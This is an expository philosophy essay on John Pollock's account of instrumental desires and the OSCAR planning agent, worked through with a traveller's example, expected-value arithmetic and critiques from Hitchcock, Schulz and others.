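# Instrumental desires: how plans produce desires that start action and further planning

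## The agent, its beliefs, its likings and its plans

An instrumental desire is a desire for something that a plan requires, and an agent has it because it has adopted that plan. For example, Ruth lives in Chicago and wants to see a friend in Los Angeles. She decides to fly, and now she wants a plane ticket. She didn't want one last week, and she wants one now because her plan requires it, not because plane tickets have become attractive in themselves.

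The American philosopher John Pollock thought that Ruth's new desire for a ticket is a distinct state, separate from her wish to see her friend and her decision to fly. On his account, it prompts her to settle what the plan leaves open, such as which flight to take and how to pay for it. Alternatively, the desire might be only her wish to see her friend combined with her belief that she needs a ticket to get there. Or her decision to fly might already commit her to whatever flying takes, so that a further desire would add nothing.

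### Pollock and the design stance

Pollock was a professor of philosophy and cognitive science at the University of Arizona, where he directed the OSCAR Project. According to his homepage, *John L. Pollock*, the project's goal was to formulate a general theory of rationality and implement it in an artificial agent. The Canadian philosopher David Hitchcock (1999) writes in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality* that Pollock "is trying to build a person." Pollock believed that a finished OSCAR would have thoughts and feelings, and with them the moral standing of a human being, but his theory of desire does not depend on that belief.

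Pollock introduced the theory's basic picture of an agent in *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993) and worked it out in the book *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995), which is the source of the account of instrumental desires. The article *Planning Agents* (1999) deals with how an agent makes and carries out plans, and the book *Thinking about Acting* (2006) deals with how it should decide. In the annotated list *Publications* (2013), Pollock describes the 2006 book's question as what one should do given one's actual cognitive limitations, as opposed to what an ideal agent would do.

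Philosophers usually test a principle of rationality against their intuitions about cases. In *Rational Cognition*, an undated book draft, Pollock accepts such intuitions only as evidence of how human beings happen to reason, much as a native speaker's sense of grammar is evidence about one language. To learn what any rational agent needs, he takes up what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the design stance. He imagines having to build a thinking agent and looks for the problems that every builder would face.

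The main problem is that thinking takes time and memory. On a common reading of decision theory, a rational agent considers every available action and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. No real agent could do this, because there are infinitely many possible actions. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition* (2001), shows that simplifying the world helps little. If only 300 facts matter to the agent, each either true or false, there are still 2³⁰⁰ possible states of the world. That is roughly 10⁹⁰, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe (about 10⁷⁸, by the estimate Pollock uses). A complete policy would have to prescribe an action for each state.

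So the agent needs shortcuts, and goals are the main one. Ruth would never finish if she tried out plans at random. She can instead start from the goal of seeing her friend and look for ways to reach it. Each plan she finds this way has something in its favour from the start, because it would get her something she values. This presumption is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable for now but may have to be withdrawn, for example if the fare turns out to be ruinous. The agent also needs what Pollock calls Q&I ("quick and inflexible") modules, which give answers without explicit reasoning, though reasoning can override them. A person catching a baseball does not calculate a parabola, and a person who touches a hot stove should not stop to deliberate.

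One may object that a design can only be good or bad for some purpose, and that nobody has said what a rational agent is for. Pollock answers that much the same equipment, including defeasible reasoning and long-range planning, would serve an agent built to survive, one built to spread its genes, and a kamikaze robot whose builders want neither. That seems right, but he also says that there is often only one *obvious* way to solve a design problem, and there may be less obvious ways. The design stance gives good reason to think that an agent with a half-finished plan needs something to bring it back to the unfinished part, but it leaves open whether that something has to be a desire.

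### Once round the loop

Pollock describes a rational agent as repeating what he calls the doxastic-conative loop ("doxastic" for belief, "conative" for liking and wanting). The agent forms beliefs about the world, evaluates the world as its beliefs represent it, makes plans to bring the world more to its liking, and acts on those plans. Its actions change the world, and the loop starts again with new beliefs.

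Ruth starts with the belief that her friend has moved away and that they have not met for a year. She likes her situation less than she might. She adopts the goal of seeing her friend, works out some ways of doing so (fly, drive, take the train), compares them, adopts one and carries it out. Pollock divides this practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, into five parts: evaluating the world, adopting goals, constructing plans, adopting plans and executing them. Instrumental desires come between adopting a plan and executing it.

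The steps do not always happen in the order listed. In *Planning Agents* (1999), Pollock gives the example of a flight to Los Angeles. To fly there he must buy a ticket, and to buy a ticket he must know the flight schedules, but he can adopt the plan to fly today before looking up the schedules. Planning therefore keeps raising questions of fact, and the agent has to go back to forming beliefs to answer them. Pollock does not mention a desire for the ticket in this passage, but the example shows the gap in the plan that such a desire, on the 1995 account, would prompt the agent to fill.

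Reasoning about what to do also differs in kind from reasoning about what to believe, though each depends on the other. Ruth should suspend judgement about the weather in Los Angeles if two equally trustworthy people tell her opposite things about it, but she should still pick a flight when two are equally good. Buridan's ass, which in the medieval tale starved between two equally good bales of hay, treated a practical question as if it were a factual one.

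### How much the agent likes its situation

The loop needs a measure of better and worse, and Pollock looks for it outside desires because desires can be mistaken. He imagines a woman who longs for foreign travel and can at last afford it. The flights bore her, she hates the food, and she is frightened among strangers whose language she does not speak. If she went on wanting to travel after learning all this, we would think her irrational. Something other than the desire must be showing her that it was a bad one.

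Pollock takes that something to be situation-liking, which is how much an agent likes its whole present situation as it believes it to be. He takes this to be a feeling in human beings, a general sense of satisfaction with no particular object. A patient having a tooth filled may like his situation less today than he will tomorrow, even though tomorrow he will believe he lives in the same world, including the visit to the dentist.

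An agent may like its situation only because it has false beliefs about it. Pollock illustrates this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which can make its user believe anything. The machine could delight Pollock by making him believe he had found a unified theory of physics, but the belief would be false, and he does not regard the delight as a reason to climb in. The relevant measure is therefore how much the agent *would* like its situation if its beliefs about that situation were true and complete enough.

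Plans concern the future, and the future is uncertain. An agent therefore judges a plan by its expected likability, the average of how likable the possible outcomes are, each weighted by its probability:

expected likability of a plan = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome if the agent adopts the plan, L₁ is how likable that outcome would be, and so on through all n outcomes. Suppose Ruth thinks it 80 per cent likely that her friend will be free. A weekend together rates 10 on her scale, and a weekend alone in a hotel rates −5. The expected likability of flying is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. If staying at home is certain to rate 2, flying is the better plan by 5 points. She needs only that difference, so she can ignore the many things in her life that the trip wouldn't change.

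In *Evaluative Cognition* Pollock refines this in two ways. A trip takes time, and Ruth's liking for her situation will go up and down in the course of it, so he treats situation-liking as a *rate* and adds it up over time:

value of an outcome = ∫ L(t) dt

with L(t) as the agent's situation-liking at time t, and the sum running from the moment of action to the end of the agent's life. Ten hours of travel at −1 an hour and forty hours of company at +2 an hour contribute −10 + 80 = 70. The other refinement is that the agent weighs a change to its whole set of plans and never one plan alone. An urgent errand might leave time for only a rushed visit to a friend, and then the best change may be to adopt the errand and drop the visit in one go.

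The agent only has to adopt a plan that does at least as well as any other plan it has considered. By 2006 Pollock had given up even the ideal of a best plan. He held that the agent should find a good overall plan and improve it as better ones turn up.

All this arithmetic requires likings that come in amounts. A mere ranking of preferences will not do, since nobody can multiply "third favourite" by 0.8. Pollock adds that a ranking would not fit into any head. With 150 basic features that matter to an agent, he reckons that a ranking of their combinations would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries. An agent that stores amounts can get by with about 300, because it can work out the value of most combinations by addition. (Not all of them: vanilla ice cream loses much of its value straight after a dill pickle, and the agent has to store that case separately.)

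Yet people do not find numbers when they look into their feelings, which Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002), calls an obvious objection to the model. Pollock replies that people handle quantities without numbers all the time. They can see that one line is twice as long as another, and they can sketch a figure whose area is about the average of three irregular ones. He suggests that they weigh up a plan in the same rough way, with a Q&I module that will "mush them all together". Hitchcock reports, with some surprise, that the people he asked had no trouble rating how good they felt on a scale of 1 to 10. This is encouraging, but people can check their judgments of length with a ruler, and no instrument exists for checking judgments of liking. Pollock admits that the details of a numerical scale "remain to be worked out".

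### Seven components

Hitchcock counts seven kinds of state in the model of 1995:

- Beliefs represent the agent's situation and the likely results of its plans.
- Situation-likings are the basic measure of value, for the agent's situation taken as a whole.
- Feature-likings attach to a *kind* of situation, such as eating Greek food, and spare the agent the work of calculating what it would like.
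- Primitive desires set goals and start planning; they come from reasoning or from optative dispositions, tendencies to adopt certain goals without reasoning about their value.
- Instrumental desires come from adopting a partial plan, one that leaves some steps, times or methods undecided, and they start further planning.
- Present-tense action desires are desires to do a particular thing now, and they start the action.
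- Intentions are the agent's adopted plans.

Ruth's wish to see her friend is a primitive desire, her decision to fly is an intention, and her wish for a ticket is an instrumental desire. When she sits down at her computer and wants to press "buy", she has a present-tense action desire.

### The older model of belief and desire

Most philosophers have used models with far fewer parts. Hitchcock traces the simplest model to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where deliberation begins with a wish for some end. The reasoner looks for a means to that end, then for a means to that means, until he reaches something he can do, which he does immediately. If he finds several means, he takes the easiest and finest. David Hume gave the modern version in the *Treatise of Human Nature*, which uses only a desire to supply the end and beliefs to supply the means. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only if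 it rests on a false belief or if the agent picks means that will not achieve the end.

Hume can explain the disappointed traveller, who was wrong about what travel would be like, but addicts are harder for him. An addict may know exactly what the drug does and how to get it, and may still be right to think that life would be better without the craving. Hitchcock considers it a great strength of Pollock's model that it can explain this. On the model, satisfying the desire leaves the addict in a situation he likes less than he would like the alternative. A follower of Hume could answer that the addict has other desires, for health or for money, that outweigh the craving. Pollock would then ask why they *should* outweigh it when the craving is stronger.

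The main problem with applying the older model to Ruth's ticket is timing. Aristotle's reasoner acts as soon as he has found his means, but Ruth may decide three weeks before she leaves that she will fly, without having chosen a flight. Meanwhile, she has to remember her unfinished plan and keep returning to it. Michael Bratman had already added intentions to beliefs and desires for similar reasons, and Pollock adopted them. Pollock then added the two kinds of liking and divided desire into three kinds: the desire that sets Ruth's goal, the one that sends her back to her plan, and the one that makes her press the button.

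## Where primitive desires come from

Ruth has no reason to look at flights or trains until she wants to see her friend, so this desire comes before any plan. Pollock therefore has to explain how an agent gets a desire that it does not derive from a plan. Designers of planning programs have mostly taken this step for granted. Wassel and Thomason observe in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals* that research has concentrated on finding actions that reach a given goal and paid little attention to how an agent gets from raw desires to reasonable goals.

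### How goals direct the search for plans

At first sight, an agent could do without goals and find a good plan by evaluating plans directly. A plan is good or bad because of all its effects, including side effects. Even the value of reaching a goal depends on the plan. For example, eating ice cream can have a different value if the plan has the agent eat a dill pickle first.

Some planning programs, called Markov decision planners, choose actions without using goals. Such a program builds a tree in which each node is a possible state of the world and each link is an action that leads, with some probability, from one state to another. It assigns a value to every node and then searches for the best action in every state.

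Pollock objects that the tree is far too big, since even 300 facts make more states than any agent could list. The agent has to choose as its goals a few features of the world that it can change and that usually make the whole better or worse when they change. Ruth chooses being with her friend and works backwards from there. To be with her friend she must be in Los Angeles, and to be there she must travel. Because she starts from this goal, she never considers unrelated plans, such as repainting the kitchen.

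A goal has to be something the agent values and thinks will not, or may not, happen unless it acts. If Ruth's friend has already booked a flight to Chicago, Ruth may look forward to the visit, but she has nothing to plan for. Primitive desire is therefore narrower than everyday wanting, which includes hoping for good weather.

The argument from size is convincing against a complete policy, but there may be other ways to narrow the search. A chess program can work forwards from the present position, estimate how good each line is and drop the poor ones. Pollock's best answer is that a chess program has a short list of legal moves at each turn, whereas Ruth has no list of everything she could do this month. She uses her goal to find the actions worth considering.

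### Desires that come without reasoning

Some primitive desires come from optative dispositions, such as the built-in human dispositions to relieve hunger, avoid pain and pursue pleasure. These dispositions are Q&I modules, so reasoning can overrule them.

In Pollock's *The Theoretical Basis*, an undated chapter on the OSCAR program, desires enter the agent's reasoning alongside perceptions and play a similar role. If an apple looks red, the agent has a reason to believe that it is red, unless the agent learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Similarly, a desire for the apple gives the agent a reason to make eating it a goal, unless the agent learns that the apple is rotten. OSCAR has a standing interest in finding suitable goals, and when it finds one, it adds the question of which plans would achieve that goal to its list.

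The agent needs this shortcut most when it has learned little. To *calculate* that eating is a good goal, a newborn would have to know that food relieves hunger, how reliably it does so, and how much more it would like its situation afterward. It has to eat long before it can learn any of this. Pollock notes that a child quickly learns that a candle flame hurts, but that in a hostile environment without adults, it would not live long enough to learn much else. He expects an artificial agent to need protection and tutoring in its infancy too.

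Only some goals can be built in. Pollock's argument concerns dispositions to like certain situations, but it also applies to goals. A designer who wants an agent to value democracy must first give it the concept of democracy, which requires knowing a good deal about the world. If the designer builds in all that knowledge, the agent will fail in any world that differs from the one the designer had in mind. Hunger, thirst and pain can be built in because they need no concepts. A few simple concepts might also be innate. A field mouse fears the shadow of a hawk, and Pollock thinks evolution could have built in a fear of that shape but probably not a fear of hawks. He finds innate concepts of the agent itself and its own kind more plausible, since these do not change with the environment, and he suggests that our feelings about property and revenge may depend on them.

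The remaining dispositions come from conditioning. Ruth may have felt better in her friend's company so often that just thinking of her friend now makes her want to go, without judging how good the visit would be. Pollock calls conditioning "a rather crude mechanism". It could attach value to democracy only through a long chain of associations that starts with bodily states such as hunger and pain. He leaves open whether more complicated social feelings could arise this way. He accepts conditioning because he can think of no other way to get from bodily states to beliefs.

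People also pick up goals by talking to one another. For example, Ruth may want to go to Lisbon after a colleague praises it. Hitchcock complains that the model is "solipsistic", meaning that it doesn't account for what other agents tell the agent. This seems to be a gap in the account of primitive desires, though perhaps not a fundamental one. If OSCAR could understand the colleague, it could treat the praise as evidence that it would like Lisbon, and reason from that.

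### Desires that come from comparing values

An agent with more experience can reason its way to a goal. It considers a situation with certain features, such as a weekend in her friend's company, and estimates its expected likability. It makes the same estimate for the situation that would otherwise come about. If the situation with those features comes out higher, the agent forms a desire for it:

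expected likability of the goal > expected likability of what would otherwise happen

Suppose a weekend with her friend rates 10 for Ruth if they get on and 0 if they quarrel, which happens one time in five. The expected likability of the goal is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A weekend at home rates 2, so she should want to see her friend. The fare and the hours at the airport are not yet counted, because they belong to particular plans. If every way of getting to Los Angeles would subtract more than 6 points, seeing her friend would still be a suitable goal, but she would have no plan worth adopting.

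Ruth's figures come from her feature-likings, which ought to reflect how much each feature has added to her liking for her situation in the past, summed over time. She cannot have tried every combination of features, so she has to work some of them out. Pollock's rule is to add the values of the parts and subtract whatever she has counted twice. Say that dinner with her friend is worth 8 and a walk with her friend is worth 7, and that 5 points of each are simply for the company. Then

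value of dinner and a walk with her friend = 8 + 7 − 5 = 10

The rule is defeasible, and Pollock bases it on how we reason about causes. If something has an effect in one situation, we expect it to have the same effect in a more detailed situation until we find out otherwise, as we do with the pickle.

The agent can use the same comparison to check the desires that its optative dispositions produce. The smell of a dish full of garlic may give Pollock an overwhelming desire to eat it, although he knows that it won't taste as good as he imagines and that he'll regret eating it when it upsets his stomach. According to *The Theoretical Basis*, his belief that the dish's expected likability is too low should override the desire, so that he doesn't adopt the goal of eating it.

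### Desires that resist reasoning

*The Theoretical Basis* adds that human beings sometimes find this difficult. In his 1995 book, Pollock requires more than overriding. According to Hitchcock, Pollock holds that a fully rational agent would lose a desire on concluding that its goal was bad, and gain one on concluding that a goal was good. Pollock concedes that people fall short in both respects.

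Pollock gives himself as an example of the second failure. He always enjoys skiing and knows it, but knowing it does not make him want to go, which he considers irrational. The philosopher Tom Christiano pointed out to him that people have ways around the problem. If a friend suggests a ski trip, Pollock can agree to it, knowing that he will go to avoid disappointing the friend and will then enjoy himself.

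The first failure matters for a well-known theory of value. Many philosophers, following Henry Sidgwick, hold that what is good for a person is what that person would desire if fully informed. Pollock replies that someone can know everything relevant about a compulsion, including that satisfying it will bring no pleasure, and still have it. What a person should desire may therefore differ from what they would desire with all the facts.

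Pollock's draft *Rational Cognition* argues that the account can be right even though people often fail to follow it. The rules of rationality describe what we know how to do, which is often better than what we actually do. An expert golfer sometimes swings badly, and can usually feel that the swing was wrong. In the same way, the person with the compulsion can tell that something is wrong with the desire.

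However, Pollock also argues in the draft that a proposed rule is not a rule of human rationality if human psychology makes it impossible to follow. By that test, his rule "lose every desire you judge to be bad" cannot be a rule of human rationality, because some compulsions persist however clearly the person judges them to be bad. The weaker rule in *The Theoretical Basis*, not to adopt the object of such a desire as a goal, fits the test better, since people can often follow it even while the desire persists. Pollock could keep the stronger rule for agents in general, and an engineer could perhaps build an agent that obeys it.

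The skiing example also raises doubt about whether the two sources produce the same kind of state. Hunger produces a felt desire. Judging that skiing would be enjoyable produces no such feeling in Pollock, but he could presumably still make skiing a goal and book a trip. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2025) distinguishes felt desires, which are closely related to pleasure, from goal states, and he thinks many philosophers confuse the two. On his view, pleasure and displeasure enter into nearly all decisions, which is more than the usual belief-desire model allows. If his distinction is right, Pollock's term "primitive desire" may cover both a feeling that prompts a goal and the state of having the goal. This ambiguity would not harm the design, since either state can start the search for a plan, but the distinction would explain why the judgement so often occurs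 without the feeling.

### Whether liking comes in amounts

Ruth's comparison involved multiplying likings by probabilities, so the objection that people cannot put numbers on their feelings applies to goals as well as to plans. Pollock thought that goals required less precise values. In *Evaluative Cognition* he says that an agent can select a goal simply because its value is positive. A ranking is enough for that if every likely outcome of reaching the goal is better than staying put. But for Ruth a quarrel would be worse than a weekend at home, and she cannot tell from a ranking whether a four-in-five chance of a good outcome makes up for a one-in-five chance of a quarrel.

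Pollock's 1995 book contains an answer to the objection Hitchcock later published. Pollock held that people have a "quantitative feel" for how much they like a situation, which lets them compare differences in liking. For any four situations a, b, c and d, if Ruth likes a more than b and c more than d, she should be able to tell whether the first difference is larger than the second.

Enough comparisons of this sort yield a scale. Suppose Ruth finds the step from a lonely Sunday to an ordinary one as big as the step from an ordinary Sunday to one with a long phone call from her friend. The step from the phone call to a visit feels as big as those two together. If the lonely Sunday is 0 and the ordinary one is 1, the phone call is 2 and the visit is 4. She could also have started at 10 and counted each unit as 5, which would give 10, 15, 20 and 30. Both scales lead to the same decisions. For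 example, on either scale an even chance of a visit or a lonely Sunday is exactly as good as a certain phone call.

Hitchcock finds the quantitative feel plausible but reasonably doubts the further assumptions that Pollock needs to turn it into a full scale. One of these assumptions is that steps in satisfaction add up. If the step from a to b is bigger than the step from d to e, and the step from b to c is bigger than the step from e to f, then the step from a to c must be bigger than the step from d to f. Whether people's judgements about their own satisfaction are that orderly is an empirical question that introspection alone won't answer.

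Economists derive a scale differently. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences include preferences between wagers and obey certain axioms, those preferences determine a scale of value. If Ruth were indifferent between a guaranteed phone call and an even chance of the other two Sundays, the phone call would be halfway between them on the scale. Pollock accepts the theorem but says that it shows only that a scale *exists*. Even if a mathematician could construct the scale from an agent's choices, the agent itself needs access to it to use the amounts when choosing a plan.

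### Rankings and storage

Pollock's other objection to a ranking was that it would be too large for any mind to hold, even after the agent left things out. Leaving out everything the agent is indifferent to hardly helps. Ruth cares about seeing her friend, so she also cares about seeing her friend while there are six pigeons on the roof, and about seeing her friend while there are seven. The agent might then leave out details that make no difference, such as the pigeons. The ranking would still include every combination of the features that do matter, and Pollock estimates that 150 such features would produce at least 2³⁰⁰ entries.

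That figure is too high. He seems to count each feature's presence and absence as separate items, which includes impossible combinations where a feature is both present and absent. If each feature is either present or absent, 150 features make 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵. The human brain still couldn't store a ranking of that many combinations, since the estimate Pollock cites for its storage capacity is only about 10⁹ bits.

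The more serious weakness is that Pollock compares a ranking written out in full with a compressed store of amounts, when rankings can be compressed too. An agent could list its 150 features in order of importance and compare any two situations by the most important feature on which they differ, much as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter on which they differ. This list has only 150 entries, yet it ranks all 10⁴⁵ combinations without amounts. For such an agent, no number of small pleasures could outweigh a more important one, and the agent couldn't tell whether a large gain was worth a small risk. These problems would remain even if storage were unlimited, so Pollock's case for amounts is stronger on grounds of trade-offs and risk than on grounds of storage.

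The philosopher Armin Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, also concludes that computational efficiency cannot settle whether desires or preferences are more basic. Schulz says the same of the structure of rational choice theory, the formal theory of choice that economists use. Schulz leans towards preferences because they make it easier to explain certain patterns in actual decisions.

Schulz cites several studies of intransitive choice, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C but also prefers C to A. Fixed amounts of liking cannot produce this pattern, because if someone likes A more than B and B more than C, they must like A more than C. An agent that compares its options two at a time could easily produce it. Pollock could answer that he is describing how a rational agent should evaluate its options, and that intransitive choice is a mistake, like the golfer's bad swing. That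 answer defends his theory of what an agent should do, but Schulz's evidence still counts against his further claim that human beings actually store their values as amounts.

### What changed in 2006

In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock still argues that it is computationally impossible for an agent's values to rest on preferences, and he calls his alternative "somewhat reminiscent of Bentham". Jeremy Bentham held that happiness is the only thing good in itself. Pollock had noted the resemblance in his earlier paper, but added that Bentham was saying what is really valuable, whereas Pollock himself was describing how human beings evaluate things.

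The book differs from the 1995 account mainly in emphasis. It uses the term "state liking" instead of situation-liking, and it has a chapter on what it calls evaluative induction, which includes a section on conditioning. Pollock had already argued in *Evaluative Cognition* that an agent must be able to infer from experience what things are worth to it, and he compared this with what the philosopher Elijah Millgram calls practical induction. Optative dispositions, which were central to the 1995 account, do not appear in the book's headings.

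So the later theory is more about how an agent learns what to value than about what makes it take up a goal at a particular moment. An agent needs both. Ruth, for example, might know exactly how much she enjoys her friend's company and still go for months without thinking of a visit, just as Pollock knew that he enjoyed skiing but stayed at home.

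## How adopting a plan produces desires for its steps

Ruth wants to see her friend in Los Angeles, but she comes to want a plane ticket only after she has looked for plans, compared them and adopted one that involves flying. Her goal alone doesn't give her a reason to want a ticket, because she might drive, or find that no way of getting there is worth the trouble. Hitchcock, summarising Pollock's 1995 book, defines instrumental desires as desires that are "produced by adoption of a partial plan" and that start further planning.

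Hitchcock gives the example of planning to get his own article into a certain issue of a journal, which made him want the editor to have it by the promised deadline. In an example from his earlier paper, he wanted a copy to reach his commentator's department by Tuesday morning, because the commentator was leaving for a conference on Wednesday. Both times he wanted a result that he could bring about by post, courier or email, so he still had to work out how to do it.

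In Ruth's case the sequence has five stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A primitive desire to see her friend | A search for plans that would achieve this |
| Working backwards | The goal, and her beliefs about what various actions would bring about | Two candidate plans, flying and driving |
| Comparing | The candidates, with their costs and chances of success | Beliefs about what each plan is worth |
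| Adopting | Those beliefs, and the plans she already has | An intention to fly |
| Wanting what the plan requires | The intention | A desire for a ticket |

### Working back from the goal

The second stage uses a method called goal regression, which means reasoning from a goal back to the conditions for it. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock states it as a rule for OSCAR. To find a plan for a goal, the agent looks for an action that would achieve the goal under some condition. It then looks for a plan that would bring about the condition, and adds the action to the end of that plan:

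if (condition and action) would achieve the goal, and S is a plan for the condition, then S followed by the action is a plan for the goal

Finding S is another planning problem, so the agent applies the rule again. Ruth can reach her friend by taking a taxi from Los Angeles airport if she is at that airport. She can get there by boarding a flight if she has a ticket and is at O'Hare, in Chicago. She can get a ticket by buying one if she has the money. She does, and under Pollock's rule a plan with no steps achieves a condition that already holds, so this line of the search stops. Ruth now has a plan, whose steps she found in the reverse of the order she would take them: buy a ticket, go to O'Hare, board the flight, take a taxi.

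Pollock thinks that people reason only about the consequences that matter to what they are trying to do. An agent that reasoned forwards from its possible actions would have to sort through all their consequences. For example, striking a match displaces some air, slightly warms the atmosphere and sheds a little light on Alpha Centauri. Feeding a cat makes it heavier, which matters only if the cat is, say, balancing on a board that is about to give way.

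To board the flight, the agent must have a ticket and be at O'Hare. Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, notes that the agent usually has to plan for such conditions separately and then combine the plans, which may interfere with each other. *Planning Agents* gives an example that OSCAR solved. Horatio is in a library and wants to know Beethoven's birthday and the time. He can ask the librarian about Beethoven and read the time from a clock, but going to the clock takes him out of the library, so OSCAR's plan has him ask the librarian first.

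The agent assumes that its separate plans are compatible, and it revises them if it discovers that they aren't. Pollock points out that the agent could never finish checking this beforehand, because there could always be some interference it hasn't thought of, so an agent that demanded proof before acting would never act.

OSCAR also records what each step is for. It links a step to the condition it brings about, and links that condition to the later step that needs it. In Ruth's plan, one such link would run from *buying* through *having a ticket* to *boarding*. Pollock does not connect these links with desires in *Planning Agents*, but a designer could easily use them to produce instrumental desires. Ruth should want the condition in the middle of the link, having a ticket, so that she can take the step at the end, boarding.

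### Considering a ticket and wanting one

Ruth also works out a plan for driving, which would require an oil change and motel rooms along the way. The ticket, the oil change and the motel rooms are subgoals, things she would need *if* she followed one plan or the other, and she doesn't yet want any of them. OSCAR treats such a subgoal as a question (what would be a plan for having a ticket?), and the answer is only a belief. Ruth could finish the search, believe correctly that flying would get her to her friend, and still not intend to fly.

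Pollock arrived at this distinction through a limitation in his own program. The planner in *Planning Agents* ignores probabilities and values, so he says that its concluding that something is a plan for the goal can perhaps count as adopting the plan. This doesn't work for an agent that compares values, because it may find a plan, evaluate it, and reject it for conflicting with better plans. Pollock concludes that such an agent needs additional machinery to decide which plans to adopt.

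Before adopting a plan, an agent may still act to find out about a subgoal it is considering, but not to achieve it. Ruth can't compare flying with driving until she knows roughly what a ticket costs, and she won't find that out by thinking. According to *The Theoretical Basis*, an agent in this position forms an "epistemic desire", a desire to know something, and makes and carries out plans to satisfy it. So Ruth opens a travel website. A list of fares satisfies this desire, but once she adopts the plan to fly, she will have a desire that only getting a ticket satisfies.

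### Flying or driving

Pollock describes the comparison of plans as weighing the value of the goal, discounted by the probability of success, against the expected cost of carrying out the plan:

expected value of a plan = (probability of success × value of the goal) − expected cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that the visit is worth 100 to Ruth and staying at home is worth 0. Flying has a downside of 50, with 20 for the ticket and 30 for the journey, and a 0.8 probability of success, since flights get cancelled and her friend may be called away. Driving is more reliable, at 0.9, but it takes days each way and has a downside of 75.

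flying: 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30

driving: 0.9 × 100 − 75 = 15

Flying wins, although driving is more likely to achieve the goal.

This is a shorter form of the earlier average over outcomes. If the trip succeeds, Ruth gains 100 after spending 50, which leaves her 50 ahead. If it fails, she loses the 50 she spent. The average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−50), which is again 30. The calculation assumes that she pays the full cost either way. If the airline refunded her ticket whenever the trip fell through, the expected cost of flying would drop to 46 and the plan would be worth 34.

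Whether Ruth comes to want a ticket depends on these numbers. If the fare were 35 instead of 20, the two plans would be equally good. Above 35, she should drive, and then she would want an oil change instead of a ticket, though she would be just as keen to see her friend.

A plan's value also depends on its timing. Pollock complains that most practical planning programs adopt a plan first and schedule it afterwards. If Ruth could fly only in a week when her friend is away, the plan would be nearly worthless, so she has to consider at least a rough schedule when she compares the plans, though she can leave the exact hour open.

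### Why the agent chooses whole plans

Pollock argues in *Thinking about Acting* that an agent should choose among plans, and should perform an action because a plan it has adopted prescribes it. He considers it a mistake to evaluate actions one at a time, as decision theory usually does.

Ruth's ticket shows the difficulty. Buying it costs 20 and by itself achieves nothing. The purchase is worthwhile only if she makes the journey, which will be worth 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 once she has paid for the ticket. Suppose she is undecided and thinks there is an even chance that she will go. Then buying the ticket is worth 0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5. If she could spend the same money on a dinner that would leave her 10 better off, she should apparently choose the dinner. But both buying the ticket and making the journey would be worth 50 − 20 = 30. If she evaluates the purchase alone, she gives up this better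 option because she is unsure whether she will make the journey.

A defender of the usual theory could reply that once Ruth holds a ticket, flying will clearly be better than staying at home, so she can predict that she will fly and value the purchase at the full 30. That is correct for a plan this short. For a longer plan, she would have to predict each of her later choices by working out what to do at every step. She would then have more or less made the plan, and it would be simpler to evaluate the plan itself. The example shows why an agent with limited foresight would do better to decide on the steps together, but not that the usual theory gives the wrong answer for an agent that can foresee all its own choices.

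The value of a plan also depends on the agent's other plans. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, therefore proposes that the agent merge its plans into a single "master plan" and judge a new plan by what it adds:

contribution of a new plan = value of the master plan with it − value of the master plan without it

Suppose Ruth's only other plan is to drive to Denver for her sister's wedding, and that this plan is worth 60. Denver is on the way to Los Angeles, so driving on from there would subtract only another 40, and the drive would contribute 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50. Flying from Chicago on another weekend would still contribute 30. Her master plan would be worth 110 with the drive and 90 with the flight, so she should now drive. Because of her wedding plan, Ruth will not come to want a plane ticket, even though the wedding has nothing to do with her friend.

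Pollock argues that an agent can evaluate a master plan, though it is much bigger than a single action, by assessing its plans and their interactions defeasibly. Ruth can assume that the trip has no effect on her dental appointment or her tax return until she notices a reason to think otherwise. In most cases she has to think about only the new plan and one or two of the old ones. Pollock calls the method "locally global planning" because the agent makes small, local changes and judges them by their effect on the whole.

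### Why the agent does not wait for the best plan

Ruth compared only two of infinitely many possible plans. She could also take the train, or fly to San Diego and rent a car there. *The Theoretical Basis* allows her to adopt the better of the two plans she compared now, provided she is prepared to switch if she finds a better one later.

Pollock abandons the ideal of a best plan partly because there may be no best master plan. He also denies that an agent can meaningfully rank individual plans by their expected value. Suppose that Ruth's kitchen needs repainting and that doing it would be worth 25, whether or not she goes away. Without the wedding, driving to Los Angeles is worth 15 and flying 30. The plan "drive to Los Angeles and repaint the kitchen" is worth 40, so it ranks above "fly to Los Angeles", even though the kitchen is no reason to drive. Adding the kitchen to both plans restores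 the right order, at 40 and 55, but adding a third project to the driving plan could reverse it again. A ranking by total value is fair only if each plan covers everything she is going to do. Judging plans by their contribution avoids this problem, because repainting the kitchen contributes 25 whichever way she travels.

A less drastic revision would still have the agent choose the best option, but only from those it has in mind. In Ruth's case this gives the same result, since flying is the better of the two plans she has thought of. The main difference is that this agent has finished deciding once it has chosen, while Pollock's agent never quite finishes, because any master plan may be open to improvement. For the theory of instrumental desires, it matters only that both agents adopt a plan before they have seen all the alternatives. Ruth can therefore reasonably come to want a plane ticket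 even when a train she has never heard of would have suited her better.

### From the intention to the desire

Ruth now believes that flying is the better plan, but according to Pollock's *Rational Cognition*, that isn't enough for her to have adopted it. Someone who concludes that they should do something still has to make a practical decision before they do it. OSCAR seems to work differently. In *The Theoretical Basis*, the program represents adopting a plan as a belief that the plan *should* be adopted, so that the part of the program that reasons about facts can also reason about plans. Pollock calls this "doxastification" and says it is a belief in name only, since no fact makes it true or false.

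The two accounts are compatible if the state's effect is what matters. When OSCAR reaches this special judgement about a plan, it starts checking whether the conditions for the plan's steps hold, and it can act when they do. An ordinary belief about a plan's value has no such effect. Ruth might believe for weeks that flying would be best, and tell people so, without having decided to go.
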